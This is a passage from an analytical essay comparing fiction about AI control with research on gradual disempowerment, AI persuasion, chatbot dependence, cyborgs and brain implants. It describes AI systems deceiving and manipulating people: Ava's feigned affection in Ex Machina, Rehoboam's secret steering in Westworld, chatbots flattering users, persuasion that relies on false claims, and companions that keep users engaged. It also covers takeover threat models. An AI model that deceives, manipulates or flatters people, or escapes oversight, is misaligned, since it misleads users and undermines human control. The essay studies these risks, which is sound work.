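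Forster had much the same thought in 1909. Kuno tells his mother that people are now only the blood cells in the Machine's arteries, and that "if it could work without us, it would let us die".

The economic argument begins with wages. About 60% of American GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Businesses supply coffee because customers can pay for it, and most customers can pay because someone pays them to work. If AI systems did most of that work better or more cheaply, the money would no longer go to workers, and most people would lose their influence over what the economy produces.

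This outcome can occur even if no company wants it. A firm that insists on human oversight of every decision may lose to a rival that doesn't. Developers can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers also have to follow minimum wage and safety rules for human workers, and software has few equivalent rules. People who expect a machine to take over an occupation have less reason to train for it, so human skills decline before the machine is ready.

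Kulveit and colleagues expect culture to change through similar competition, with AI systems supplying more of the art and even the companionship that people now get from each other. People now make culture mostly for other people, which gives them some influence over the values it spreads. They would have less influence over a culture made largely by machines, and companies with a lot to gain from replacing workers could pay to make the change seem natural or desirable.

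A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would depend less on its citizens and have less reason to give them a say. Political scientists have made a similar argument about governments funded by oil. A ruler with automated police and soldiers wouldn't need people to carry out orders. AI could also give the state more influence over how citizens think and behave, which would make it harder for them to organise against the state.

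Kulveit and colleagues argue that the pressures spread between these systems, which makes it harder to use one to repair another, for instance by voting for laws that protect jobs. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers can spend some of the money on lobbying and swaying public opinion, win looser rules, and grow richer still.

In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people live comfortably on shares or government payments while AI systems make a growing proportion of economic decisions, and more and more activity serves purposes that mean nothing to people. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet their basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models absolute disempowerment as a chain in which AI becomes more capable, its use spreads, people lose their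 jobs, and they can no longer afford to survive. Because no single machine or event causes the disaster, much of the prevention would have to come late in the chain, by managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met.

The Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, uses *WALL-E* to explain a risk it calls enfeeblement, in which people hand over so many important tasks to machines that humanity can no longer govern itself. The film illustrates the result well but is less useful for explaining the cause, since its ship, the *Axiom*, has an autopilot with secret orders and a captain who can switch it off. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process with no such machine in control. Their account is closer to the treatise in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*, in which the cause is competition among the people who use the machines.

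### Objections to the disempowerment thesis

The most obvious objection is that machines have been replacing workers for more than two centuries, yet average living standards have risen enormously and labour's share of American GDP has stayed roughly stable for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, as the calculator did with arithmetic, and left people the more complex ones, whereas AI might take over the complex work as well. This forecast could be wrong. If customers kept paying for nurses, teachers and musicians because they are human, wages could shrink without disappearing.

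*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. The thesis does require AI that can replace people in most of their roles, and a technical dead end would leave institutions dependent on people. A temporary halt would weaken the argument less, because it would only postpone the loss of control unless people used the extra time to change the incentives.

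Governments have acted against powerful industries before, for example by banning child labour in factories, but at the time they needed healthy workers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear, so people who notice what is happening may be unable to stop it. Their case is weaker if AI systems do serve their users. An assistant loyal to an ordinary citizen could warn her that she was losing influence and help her organise with others. The argument that anyone who resists will lose to competitors also assumes that the competitors can't agree on common limits, and good advisers might make such agreements easier. Nevertheless, Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

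Some critics may also question whether this is a loss of control to machines, since somebody would still own the companies. A small group of owners might end up with nearly all the power. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could happen, but they think the owners might not keep control for long, because AI systems would do too much work too quickly for anyone to supervise. Everyone else would have lost their say whether or not the owners kept control.

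Susan Calvin's reply to the Coordinator would also be an objection here, because AI can't take away humanity's control over its future if humanity never had it. Kulveit and colleagues partly agree about the past, saying that human societies have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide. But those societies still relied on people, who kept some influence over them, and the ones that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. This influence is much weaker than self-government, but it has limited how badly a society can treat its people and still survive.

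## Can a machine control people by deceiving or persuading them?

Williamson's humanoids control a man by taking his tools away, whereas the machines in *The Matrix* (1999) can let people keep their tools, jobs and evenings out because none of these things is real. Thomas Anderson, a programmer who hacks under the name Neo, believes he lives in a city in 1999, but his body is in a pod about two hundred years later. Humanity has lost a war against intelligent machines, which grow people as a source of energy and pacify them with a simulation of late twentieth-century life.

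Neo makes plenty of choices inside the simulation. He sells illegal software, follows a stranger to a nightclub and turns up late for work. Nobody dictates these decisions, and they affect real people, because most of the people he meets are captives too. But he doesn't know that he is a captive, so he can't try to escape or bargain with the machines, or even resent them. His desires may well be his own, but the machines have planted the beliefs he acts on, so he serves their purposes while pursuing his own.

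Cypher, a member of the human resistance, is a harder case because he knows the truth and still wants to leave the cold, dangerous real world for the simulation. Over a simulated steak, he agrees to betray his captain if the machines will return him as a rich man who remembers nothing. The betrayal is wicked, and he kills several crewmates to carry it out, but his wish to return is better informed than anything Neo decided before his rescue. On a procedural view of autonomy, someone could choose the simulation autonomously if he understood what he was choosing. But once Cypher had forgotten the real world, he could never reconsider his choice.

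### A false relationship

In *Ex Machina* (2014), Caleb Smith works for a search engine company and wins a week at the remote home of its chief executive, Nathan. Nathan asks him to judge whether Ava, a robot with a woman's face and a visibly mechanical body, can really think. During power cuts that she secretly causes, Ava warns Caleb not to trust Nathan. She also lets him believe she is falling in love with him. When Caleb learns that Nathan means to wipe her memory, he reprograms the doors to let her out. She kills Nathan and leaves Caleb locked inside.

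Caleb plans the escape himself and outwits his employer, Nathan, to carry it out. He also has some good reasons to free Ava. She is a prisoner, Nathan has kept other robots captive before her, and wiping her memory would destroy the personality Caleb has come to know. If he would have freed any captive in her position, even one who didn't care for him, the decision was largely his own, and her pretence only misled him about what would happen next. Otherwise, her deception made the difference. The film doesn't show which is true, and Caleb might not know himself.

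Nathan deceives Caleb too. The contest was a sham. Nathan, who owns a search engine, picked Caleb because his emotional profile suggested that he would try to help Ava, and the real test was whether she could use him to escape. Ava therefore didn't have to find a lonely and decent man herself. She has a better excuse for lying than Nathan does, since she faces destruction, but that doesn't make Caleb's choice any freer.

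### Does being predictable make a person unfree?

The television series *Westworld* (2016–2022) begins in an amusement park full of robots that follow scripts. The third season moves outside the park, where a machine called Rehoboam predicts the course of every human life. Rehoboam's main creator, Serac, saw a nuclear explosion destroy Paris when he was a boy, and he uses the machine to keep humanity from destroying itself.

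Caleb Nichols, a former soldier, can find only construction work and petty crime. He later learns that Rehoboam has restricted his opportunities because it predicts that he will kill himself within ten years. He still applies for jobs, chooses his friends and decides which crimes he won't commit, but the machine has secretly limited his options because of a forecast he has never seen and can't dispute.

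A forecast of what someone will do does not by itself make that person unfree. If a woman's friend knows her well enough to predict that she will return a lost wallet, she is no less free when she returns it, because she does so for her own reasons, and those reasons made the prediction possible. The robots in Westworld's park are different. In the first season, a robot named Maeve watches a screen display her words as she speaks them, which is possible because the words come from a program that other people wrote.

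Rehoboam might still trouble the philosopher Robert Kane, since a machine that could predict everything people did would suggest that determinism is true. But if it is true, nobody had free will in Kane's sense before Serac built the machine, and destroying the machine wouldn't give it to them. Serac adds the steering, which he could stop at any time.

In the series, unpredictable people are not necessarily free. Serac locks up "outliers", people whose behaviour threatens to upset Rehoboam's forecasts, and tries to recondition them. Nichols turns out to be one of them. After his reconditioning, he caught other outliers for the system while a drug suppressed his memories. The machine controlled him far more closely than it controlled most people, even though he was harder to predict.

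Steering can also make a forecast look better than it is. Suppose that 30 out of 100 men with Nichols's history would get into serious trouble within ten years if everybody left them alone. Employers see the figure and reject all 100, and 50 of them, without work, get into trouble. Using the forecast caused 20 of those cases, but anyone who checked the records would conclude that the forecast had been too optimistic. The other 50 men lost their careers needlessly. The same forecast could have led somebody to offer the men help, which they could have accepted or refused.

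People who hear a forecast about themselves may also react to it. In *The Matrix*, a fortune-teller called the Oracle tells Neo not to worry about the vase. He turns to look for a vase and knocks it over, and she wonders aloud whether he would have broken it if she had said nothing. Serac avoids this complication by keeping Rehoboam's forecasts secret. When Dolores, a robot who has escaped from the park, sends everyone in the world their file, people riot. The riots partly support Serac's position, and the last episode suggests that Rehoboam had been delaying the collapse of society. But people could not object to the lives it had planned for them until they knew about the plans.

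### Persuasion and manipulation

Rational persuasion can be hard to tell from manipulation, which might involve faking evidence or exploiting someone's loneliness. A rough test is whether the influence would still work if the persuader explained it. If a doctor tells a patient that she is showing him the figures on lung cancer to get him to stop smoking, the figures are just as convincing. In *Ex Machina*, Ava's flirting would stop working if she told Caleb she was doing it to get him to open the door.

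The test has exceptions. Advertisements work even on people who know what advertisements are for. Someone can also pass on a false claim in good faith, which misleads the listener without manipulating her. The second exception matters a lot for AI systems, which can produce false statements even when nobody intends them to deceive.

The best evidence on how well AI systems persuade comes from text conversations between strangers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The researchers registered their plans before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted about it with a human or an AI system without being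 told which, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

Relative to that group, ordinary people recruited online shifted opinions towards the proposal by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, the best performers from an earlier persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite competitive debaters by 8.3. The AI systems shifted opinions by about 13 points. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics themselves, spent about eight hours on paid research, and were competing for prizes of up to £1,000. Many of them later practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place, but they still finished 4.1 points behind it.

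In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI systems seem to have won mainly by saying more. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limits also cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

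Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion, and participants were very bad at telling them apart. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that their partner had lied or made things up. So persuasion that sounds rational because it gives people facts can still mislead them. A woman who changes her mind after hearing 37 claims may have weighed them all carefully and still hold a view that rests on falsehoods. Her position is a milder version of Neo's, because her reasoning is her own but some of the beliefs she reasons from are false.

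### Influence that people ask for

Fictional manipulators usually have a plan and a victim who would object to it. To study influence in ordinary AI use, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition that doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. A person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Neo meets the first condition even when he does exactly what he likes. However, the definition mostly leaves out the loss of options. Someone in Nichols's position who knew about the restrictions and acted on his own values within them would count as empowered.

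A transcript rarely shows what a user truly values, so the researchers mostly counted conversations that could disempower the user. They examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. A small AI model discarded irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of distortion. Claude might confirm a delusion (reality distortion), judge on the user's behalf who is right or wrong (value judgment distortion), or write a personal message for the user to send unchanged (action distortion). On a test set, over 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's.

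Severe reality distortion was the most common severe type, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

A conversation can have the potential for distortion without causing harm. A man who asks Claude to draft a love letter, for example, may mean every word of it. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of actions that went against the user's own values in 0.018%. Some people had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These rates are probably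 too low, because someone who regrets a message may never return to tell the chatbot. The figures also depend on the judgement of AI models, cover only one company's product, and come largely from that company's own researchers.

Users mostly asked for this influence. They wanted Claude to tell them that they were right, that a partner was toxic, or what to write next. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion were rated positively more often than average. So were conversations in which users had apparently come to believe something false. Ratings were lower than average when users had acted against their own values, probably because many of them already regretted it.

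Developers train AI assistants partly on human judgements of their answers, so an assistant could learn to flatter people without anyone planning it. Direct evidence for this is weak so far. In a test on 360 invented prompts, a program that scores answers for use in training neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged answers that disempower people.

*The Matrix* and *Westworld* are misleading on this question because they show one system secretly controlling nearly everybody according to a plan. Typical users in the Claude study know that they are talking to a machine and can close the window. Secrecy may not help a persuader much, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Central control is a more realistic worry than secrecy. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies behind the most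 persuasive systems could decide which positions those systems will argue for. This would give a few firms some of Serac's power, though they would have rivals and critics who could see part of what they were doing.

The stories are more useful when the victim welcomes the influence. Cypher asks to return to the simulation. In the sequel *The Matrix Reloaded* (2003), the program that designed the simulation explains that nearly everyone accepts it if given a choice, even one they are barely aware of. Caleb Smith knows from the start that Ava is a machine, but this doesn't protect him from her manipulation.

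Ava's methods also closely resemble those of AI companions, chatbots that people use as friends or partners. Users in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions that often expressed needs, which made the users feel responsible for looking after them. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him that she loved him. Unlike Ava, these companions aren't captives trying to escape. A plea for reassurance doesn't show that the program has a hidden purpose, but it can keep someone in a conversation she meant to leave.

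*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that offers conversations with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. A year is a long period for research on chatbots, but nearly two-thirds of the users dropped out, and a statistical correction can only partly make up for that. People who were already losing touch with their friends may also have turned to companions more. Of the 439 who answered twice, 108 had stopped using chatbots altogether, so at least some users were able to give them up.

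AI companions can also do some good. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) notes that some users feel comforted and that constant support may help people through depression or anxiety. Someone with nobody else to talk to at three in the morning may be better off with a chatbot, and may choose it knowing this.

### Do the effects last?

AI persuasion may well matter less outside experiments than the headline results suggest. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 people from the three opinion experiments answered. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect in this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

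The experiments also gave the AI unusually good conditions. The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to have a conversation, whereas a voter at home can ignore a political chatbot or argue about it with her family afterwards. Donating part of a £1 bonus is a very small sacrifice. The human persuaders were strangers, and a trusted friend or doctor might have done better against the AI. Frequent contact with people may do more to change opinion across a whole population than persuasiveness in any one conversation.

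Even so, 1.9 points is a noticeable effect from a single chat many months earlier. Some decisions also need only a brief change of mind. Ava needs Caleb to believe her for less than a week. A vote still counts if the voter returns to her old view a month later, and a message that ends a relationship may do lasting damage even if its sender regrets it the next morning.

Many people talk to chatbots repeatedly, but nobody knows yet whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) draws on a study run with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. It reports substantial changes in preference among participants who discussed personal subjects or whatever they liked, and argues that people who start receiving emotional support from AI become more likely to seek it there again. These participants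 used an ordinary chatbot that nobody had instructed to act as a companion.

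## Why do cyborgs stand for the loss of the self, and do AI risk researchers share the fear?

Fiction often treats cyborgs, living beings with built-in artificial parts, as people who have lost themselves. One reason is that a device inside a person's head could change what they do without having to convince them of anything. Ava, the robot in *Ex Machina*, by contrast, can influence Caleb only through what he sees and hears. The scientists who coined the word "cyborg" hoped instead to give astronauts more freedom by sparing them the work of staying alive (Clynes and Kline, *Cyborgs and Space*, 1960).

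"Cyborgs and Space" compares an astronaut in a sealed cabin to a fish that tries to live on land by carrying a little water along, and suggests it would be wiser to alter the astronaut. Its main example is a small capsule that sits inside the body and slowly releases a drug. The capsule would be part of a control loop, in which a sensor measures the astronaut's blood pressure and the device adjusts the dose according to the difference between the reading and a reference value chosen for conditions in space. An astronaut who had to keep making such adjustments himself would become "a slave to the machine", while the loop would leave him free to explore, create, think and feel.

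The body already regulates blood pressure automatically, so a device that does the same takes nothing from a person's autonomy. Clynes and Kline's proposal for treating psychosis is more troubling. An astronaut who becomes psychotic on a long voyage may deny that anything is wrong and refuse medication, so they want a crewmate, or someone on Earth, to be able to trigger an injection. This is defensible, because psychosis can destroy the competence that autonomy requires. But the injection would work equally well on a sane astronaut who had refused an order. *Life* magazine printed a painting of a cyborg astronaut in July 1960, and a caption on Cyberneticzoo's page *1960 – Cyborg* mentions electrodes in the pleasure centres of his brain to help him endure boredom.

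### Feeling, individuality, command and memory

Six years later the British television series *Doctor Who* introduced the Cybermen, monsters based on this idea. Their inventor, Kit Pedler, was a medical researcher who studied the eye. We Are Cult's *The man behind the Cybermen* (2016) connects them with the proposals of the time for altering space pilots, including the suggestion that pilots might do without breathing. In Pedler's original script for the last episode of "The Tenth Planet" (1966), the Cybermen plan to operate on the Doctor and his companion Polly so that the two can survive a journey through space, much the same operation that Clynes and Kline had imagined for volunteers.

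Geraghty (2008) recounts in *From Balaclavas to Jumpsuits* that Pedler had a phobia of "dehumanising medicine" and expected surgeons to replace so many parts that nobody could tell how much of the original person remained. In the story, the Cybermen's ancestors were people like us whose lives were getting shorter. Their scientists made spare parts for their bodies and then removed certain "weaknesses", meaning emotions, from their brains. In the transcript on TARDIS Guide, Polly is appalled that a Cyberman doesn't care about two astronauts who are about to die. It replies that people are dying all over her world and she doesn't care about them. This is a fair reply and shows that the Cyberman can still reason, but it can't see why anybody's death should matter, and it now wants only to survive.

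The Cybermen have lost feeling, and with it most of a person's reasons for choosing one thing over another. Clynes and Kline wanted to automate the body's upkeep so that the astronaut could get on with living, but the Cybermen have little life beyond that upkeep. Still, the story doesn't quite support Pedler's fear of spare parts. An artificial heart doesn't stop anyone from loving her children, and the Cybermen's scientists had to remove emotion as a separate step.

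The Borg, who first appeared in *Star Trek: The Next Generation* in 1989, take away individuality by using implants to join the people they capture into a single collective mind. According to an essay on *Star Trek: First Contact* in the collection *Aliens R Us*, the Borg are most frightening because they absorb their enemies more than they kill them. When they capture Captain Picard in "The Best of Both Worlds" (1990), he tells them that his culture is based on freedom and self-determination, and they answer that both are irrelevant (quoted by the Prindle Institute). He next appears on his old ship's screen as Locutus and tells his crew, "Your life, as it has been, is over" (TrekCore, *Episode Quotes*).

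Picard apparently lost control of his actions more than he lost his identity. SlashFilm's *Borg Assimilated Captain Picard in Star Trek The Next Generation* describes a scene after his rescue in which he breaks down and tells his brother that the Borg used him to kill and that he couldn't stop them. Someone completely absorbed into the collective would not have wanted to stop them, so part of Picard apparently stayed intact and watched.

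A better example of lost individuality is Hugh, a young Borg whom Picard's crew find injured in "I, Borg" (1992). Picard plans to send him back carrying a program that will destroy the whole collective. Tor.com's *Star Trek: The Next Generation Rewatch* (2012) recounts how a friend, aghast that Picard hasn't spoken to Hugh, says he should at least look him in the eye first. Picard then tests Hugh by pretending to be Locutus and ordering him to help absorb the crew. Hugh refuses and starts to call himself "I". Picard gives up the plan, which would have used Hugh as a weapon much as the Borg had used him.

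Rescuing someone can also mean overriding her choice. In *Star Trek: Voyager* (1995–2001), Captain Janeway cuts a woman called Seven of Nine off from the Borg and refuses to let her return, because she thinks Seven isn't yet able to decide. Seven says this makes Janeway no different from the Borg. Janeway can reasonably answer that Seven's wish to belong to the Borg may not be fully her own, since they took her as a small child and gave her that wish. But any rescuer could use the same answer to ignore what a captive says she wants. Janeway's position is sound only because she expects Seven to make her own decisions later.

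In *RoboCop* (1987), an employer overrides a man's will, rather than an alien collective. Criminals shoot Alex Murphy, a Detroit policeman, and the company that runs the police rebuilds him as a cyborg. An executive explains that Murphy signed release forms when he joined the force and is legally dead, so they can do what they like with him. The company wipes his memory and gives him three directives about serving the public and upholding the law, plus a fourth that is kept secret. When Murphy tries to arrest Dick Jones, a senior executive who has ordered a murder, his body fails because the fourth directive forbids him to act against the company's senior officers.

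Murphy's feelings survive and his memories start to return. He knows what he wants to do and why, but someone else can stop his body from doing it. At the end he plays the company's board a recording of Jones confessing, but he still can't act against Jones, who is an officer of the company. The chairman then fires Jones, and Murphy shoots him. Murphy has recovered his name by this point, but he regains control of his body only because his employer lets him.

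*Ghost in the Shell*, a manga by Masamune Shirow (1989) and a film by Mamoru Oshii (1995), is set in a future Japan where most people have computer hardware in their brains, so hackers can break into their minds. A rubbish collector in the film believes he is secretly reading his wife's thoughts because she wants a divorce. The police tell him that he has no wife or child, and the photograph he carries of his daughter has no child in it. Someone planted the false memories to use him for a crime.

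The rubbish collector in *Ghost in the Shell* acts for reasons that seem entirely his own, and he would pass most tests of sincerity. Unlike Neo in *The Matrix*, who is wrong about the world around him, he is wrong about his own life, which he would normally rely on to decide whether a wish was really his. Major Kusanagi, the heroine of *Ghost in the Shell*, has a less dramatic problem. Her body and much of her brain belong to the government, and she would have to return them if she resigned.

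### Does Haraway answer the fear?

Donna Haraway, an American feminist scholar who trained as a biologist, published the best-known defence of the cyborg in 1985. In the later version, *A Cyborg Manifesto* (Haraway, 1991), she argues that everybody is already a cyborg because medicine, work and war have tied human bodies so closely to machines. A cyborg world might mean "the final imposition of a grid of control on the planet", or it might mean people who are unafraid of their kinship with animals and machines, and she thinks it is a mistake to see only one of these possibilities.

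Haraway mainly criticises the idea of a self that owes nothing to anyone. She thinks this self is an illusion that has always relied on the service of others, including women, workers and colonised peoples. In her view, the many cyborg stories that mourn its loss are mourning something nobody had. She sees the machine as part of us, and argues that we can be responsible for machines and that "they do not dominate or threaten us".

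One medical case strongly supports her view. Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, had an experimental brain implant that warned her when a seizure was likely. She came to feel that she and the device had become one, and that it had made her more herself. The company that made it ran out of money, and she had to have it taken out, although she and her husband had tried to buy it. The removal made her body fully human again, but it threatened her sense of self. Frederic Gilbert and two colleagues described the case in 2023 and asked whether removing such an implant could violate a person's rights.

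Disabled readers have a related complaint about the stories. Uncanny Magazine's *Almost Human* reads the Borg as a metaphor for society's prejudice against disabled people. It points to the moment when Picard, freed from the collective but still covered in implants, says he feels "almost human". The joke works only if implants make a person less human, and Pedler's fear of spare-part surgery rests on the same assumption. Haraway answers it well. A woman with a pacemaker depends on a machine constantly and still governs her life as well as anyone.

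Haraway's argument applies much less well to Murphy. He complains, in effect, that Jones can stop his arm, not that part of him is a machine or that he depends on others. He can't be responsible for a directive he isn't allowed to read, so her claim that machines don't threaten us holds only for people who have some say over the machines they are joined to. She calls cyborgs the illegitimate offspring of militarism and patriarchal capitalism and hopes they will be unfaithful to their origins. Murphy is as unfaithful as he can be, but his body is built to enforce loyalty.

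Geordi La Forge, the blind engineer on Picard's ship in *Star Trek*, shows the difference between depending on a machine and losing control of it. He sees through a device connected to his brain, which he controls and which makes him freer. In "The Mind's Eye" (1991), enemy agents use the same connection to feed images into his brain and train him to commit a murder. Only who has access to the implant has changed. Haraway is less persuasive to critics of technology than she could be because she treats independence from machines and command over them as one ideal, when a person can give up the first and keep the second.

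### Why do cyborgs matter so little in arguments about AI takeover?

Cave and Dihal count this loss of self, which they call "inhumanity", among the basic fears about AI, but researchers who worry about an AI takeover rarely mention cyborgs. These researchers worry about machines that think much better than people do. A human brain would not help such a machine, and if the machine can pay or persuade people, it does not need to perform surgery on them.

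In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom thought brain implants were an unlikely route to superintelligence. Surgery carries risks of infection and bleeding, which a paralysed patient might accept but a healthy person probably wouldn't. A device outside the body could provide most of the same benefits. A faster connection would add little, because the eye already sends the brain nearly ten million bits a second and the slow part is making sense of them. Bostrom also doubted that linked brains could share thoughts instantly, as the Borg do. Each brain develops its own way of representing ideas, without the standard formats that computers share, so a link between two brains would need a translator, and people already have language for that.

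These doubts about whether implants would produce a superintelligence don't show that implants are safe for the people who have them. A crude device could override someone's movements without making anyone cleverer.

Researchers share part of the fear, but they look for the danger in ordinary use of AI. Some of the Claude users in the study by Sharma and colleagues disowned messages they had let the chatbot write, much as Picard could have disowned what he said as Locutus. The users had no implants and sent the messages themselves, so their loss is far milder but can spread far more easily.

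### Joining with AI to stay in control

Some people in the technology industry see the cyborg as protection against AI. Elon Musk co-founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016. At its public launch in 2019, he argued that even a harmless superintelligence would leave humanity behind, but that a fast enough link between brain and computer would give people the option of going along with it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that merging humans and machines was probably the best outcome available. In January 2026, OpenAI invested in Merge Labs, a brain-interface company he co-founded.

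The proposal makes some sense, because people lose control of machines they can no longer follow, as Wiener warned, and a better connection might help them keep up. But the limit may be the speed of human thought rather than the connection. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people think and act at about ten bits a second, however fast their senses take in information, and they expected Musk's brain to communicate with a computer at roughly the same rate.

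Suppose an AI system makes 100 decisions a second, and a supervisor needs four seconds to judge one and another second to type her answer. The system makes 500 decisions for each one she checks. A perfect implant that removed the typing would reduce this to 400. She would still have to let nearly all of them through unchecked, and a rival who did without her would go faster.

Linking a user's brain to an AI also does not by itself align the AI. A system with bad goals would gain a connection to her brain, and she may not need that connection to be safe if the system's goals are good. Brain signals might help a machine of the kind Stuart Russell proposes, because it could learn more about what she wants from them than from her behaviour. But a connection that also carried signals back to her brain would give the machine an easy way to change what she wants.

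The philosopher Susan Schneider objects for a different reason, that a person who replaced more and more of their mind with AI might not survive. The result could be a capable being that remembered the person's life but was someone else. *Ghost in the Shell* ends with this problem. A program that claims to be alive asks Kusanagi to merge with it. She wants a guarantee that she will still be herself, and it tells her there is none. She agrees anyway. Her choice seems autonomous when she makes it, but it can't protect her autonomy if she no longer exists afterward. That makes it an odd model for a policy meant to keep human beings in charge.

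### Brain implants and mental privacy

Today's implants are medical devices for small numbers of seriously ill people, except for deep brain stimulation, which doctors have used for decades to treat the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. In February 2025 American regulators approved a Medtronic version that senses activity in the patient's brain and adjusts its own current within limits that a clinician sets. This is very close to the control loop that Clynes and Kline described, and it serves the purpose they intended, which was to let people stop attending to their own bodies.

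Stimulation can occasionally change mood as well as movement. In 2004 Albert Leentjens and colleagues reported the case of a Dutch man who could move well with his stimulator on but became manic and ran up debts. With it off, he was clear-headed but bedridden. His doctors switched it off to ask what he wanted, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. To let him decide, the doctors first had to settle which of the two states he should make the decision in.

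Other implants read signals from the brain. Neuralink reported in January 2026 that 21 people had enrolled in its trials, in which paralysed patients move a cursor by intending to move. In a study published in *Cell* in August 2025, Erin Kunz and colleagues tested whether implants could also pick up inner speech, the words people say silently to themselves. With four severely paralysed participants and a vocabulary of 125,000 words, their system correctly identified up to 74% of imagined words. It also picked up some numbers when participants counted silently without being asked to say anything.

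The decoder comes closer to the intrusions in *Ghost in the Shell* than anything else in the field, though it reads words and can't plant a memory. It also requires surgery and a patient who cooperates in training it. Kunz and colleagues tested two protections. One was to train the decoder to ignore inner speech. The other was to keep it locked until the participant thought of an unusual password, which it recognised more than 98% of the time.

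Lawmakers have focused on protecting brain data. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information drawn from it. Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut passed their own rules in 2025, with Connecticut's taking effect in July 2026. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a nonbinding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, under which governments should protect mental privacy and freedom of thought.

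The American state laws would give the rubbish collector in *Ghost in the Shell* some protection against a company that sold recordings of his brain. They would do little for Murphy, whose problem is the instructions put into him, and he would have to rely on medical device rules and ordinary criminal law. California's definition of neural data also excludes anything a company infers from other sources. A firm that measures a user's mood through a headset has to treat the result as sensitive, but if a chatbot infers the same mood from her messages, the result isn't neural data.

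## Is the case for AI risk itself a kind of science fiction?

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it. Some critics replied that the signatories had mistaken a film plot for a forecast. If these critics are right, comparing the stories with the research makes little sense, because the research is also fiction.

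The literary scholar Teresa Heffernan argues at length in *Orga is not Mecha* (2023) that the case for AI risk is a kind of science fiction. "Orga" and "mecha" are the words for living things and machines in the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001). Heffernan argues that people who read fiction literally turn it into a myth that serves a ruling elite. In her view, those in the AI industry who sincerely fear rogue machines can't bear to acknowledge the damage their industry does to society and the climate, so they unconsciously replace it with an imaginary enemy.

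In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), the artist and researcher Dejan Grba says that most stories about superintelligence would mean the same if the word were replaced with "magic", "miracle" or "deity". Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on AI and existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. They concluded that the predicted catastrophes are mostly "wishful worries", problems it would be nice to have compared with the real ones.

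The critics claim that the fear of AI came from fiction, that it serves somebody's interests, and that it is false. They often make these claims together, but any one of them could be true without the others.

### Where the fear came from

Heffernan's best evidence for the first claim is Turing's reference to *Erewhon* when he predicted that machines would take control. She says he took a joke literally, and points out how silly the Erewhonians are. They argue for years about whether to get rid of a mangle, a device with rollers for wringing out laundry, before deciding that it is dangerous. Butler later called the novel's argument about machines a "specious misuse of analogy".

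Perhaps he did, but Turing gave his own reasons for the prediction. Novelists described the danger first, but neither Good's argument nor Wiener's depended on fiction.

Other scholars trace the idea to religion. The religious studies scholar Robert Geraci coined the term "Apocalyptic AI" for the predictions of Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) explains that these predictions borrow their structure from Jewish and Christian texts such as the Book of Revelation. Kurzweil and Moravec divide mind from body and are dissatisfied with brains that learn slowly and bodies that die. They promise a glorious new world of computation, which people will enter by uploading their minds into machines. Their predictions also copy the two stages of some Christian prophecy, with a paradise on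 Earth followed by the end of biological life.

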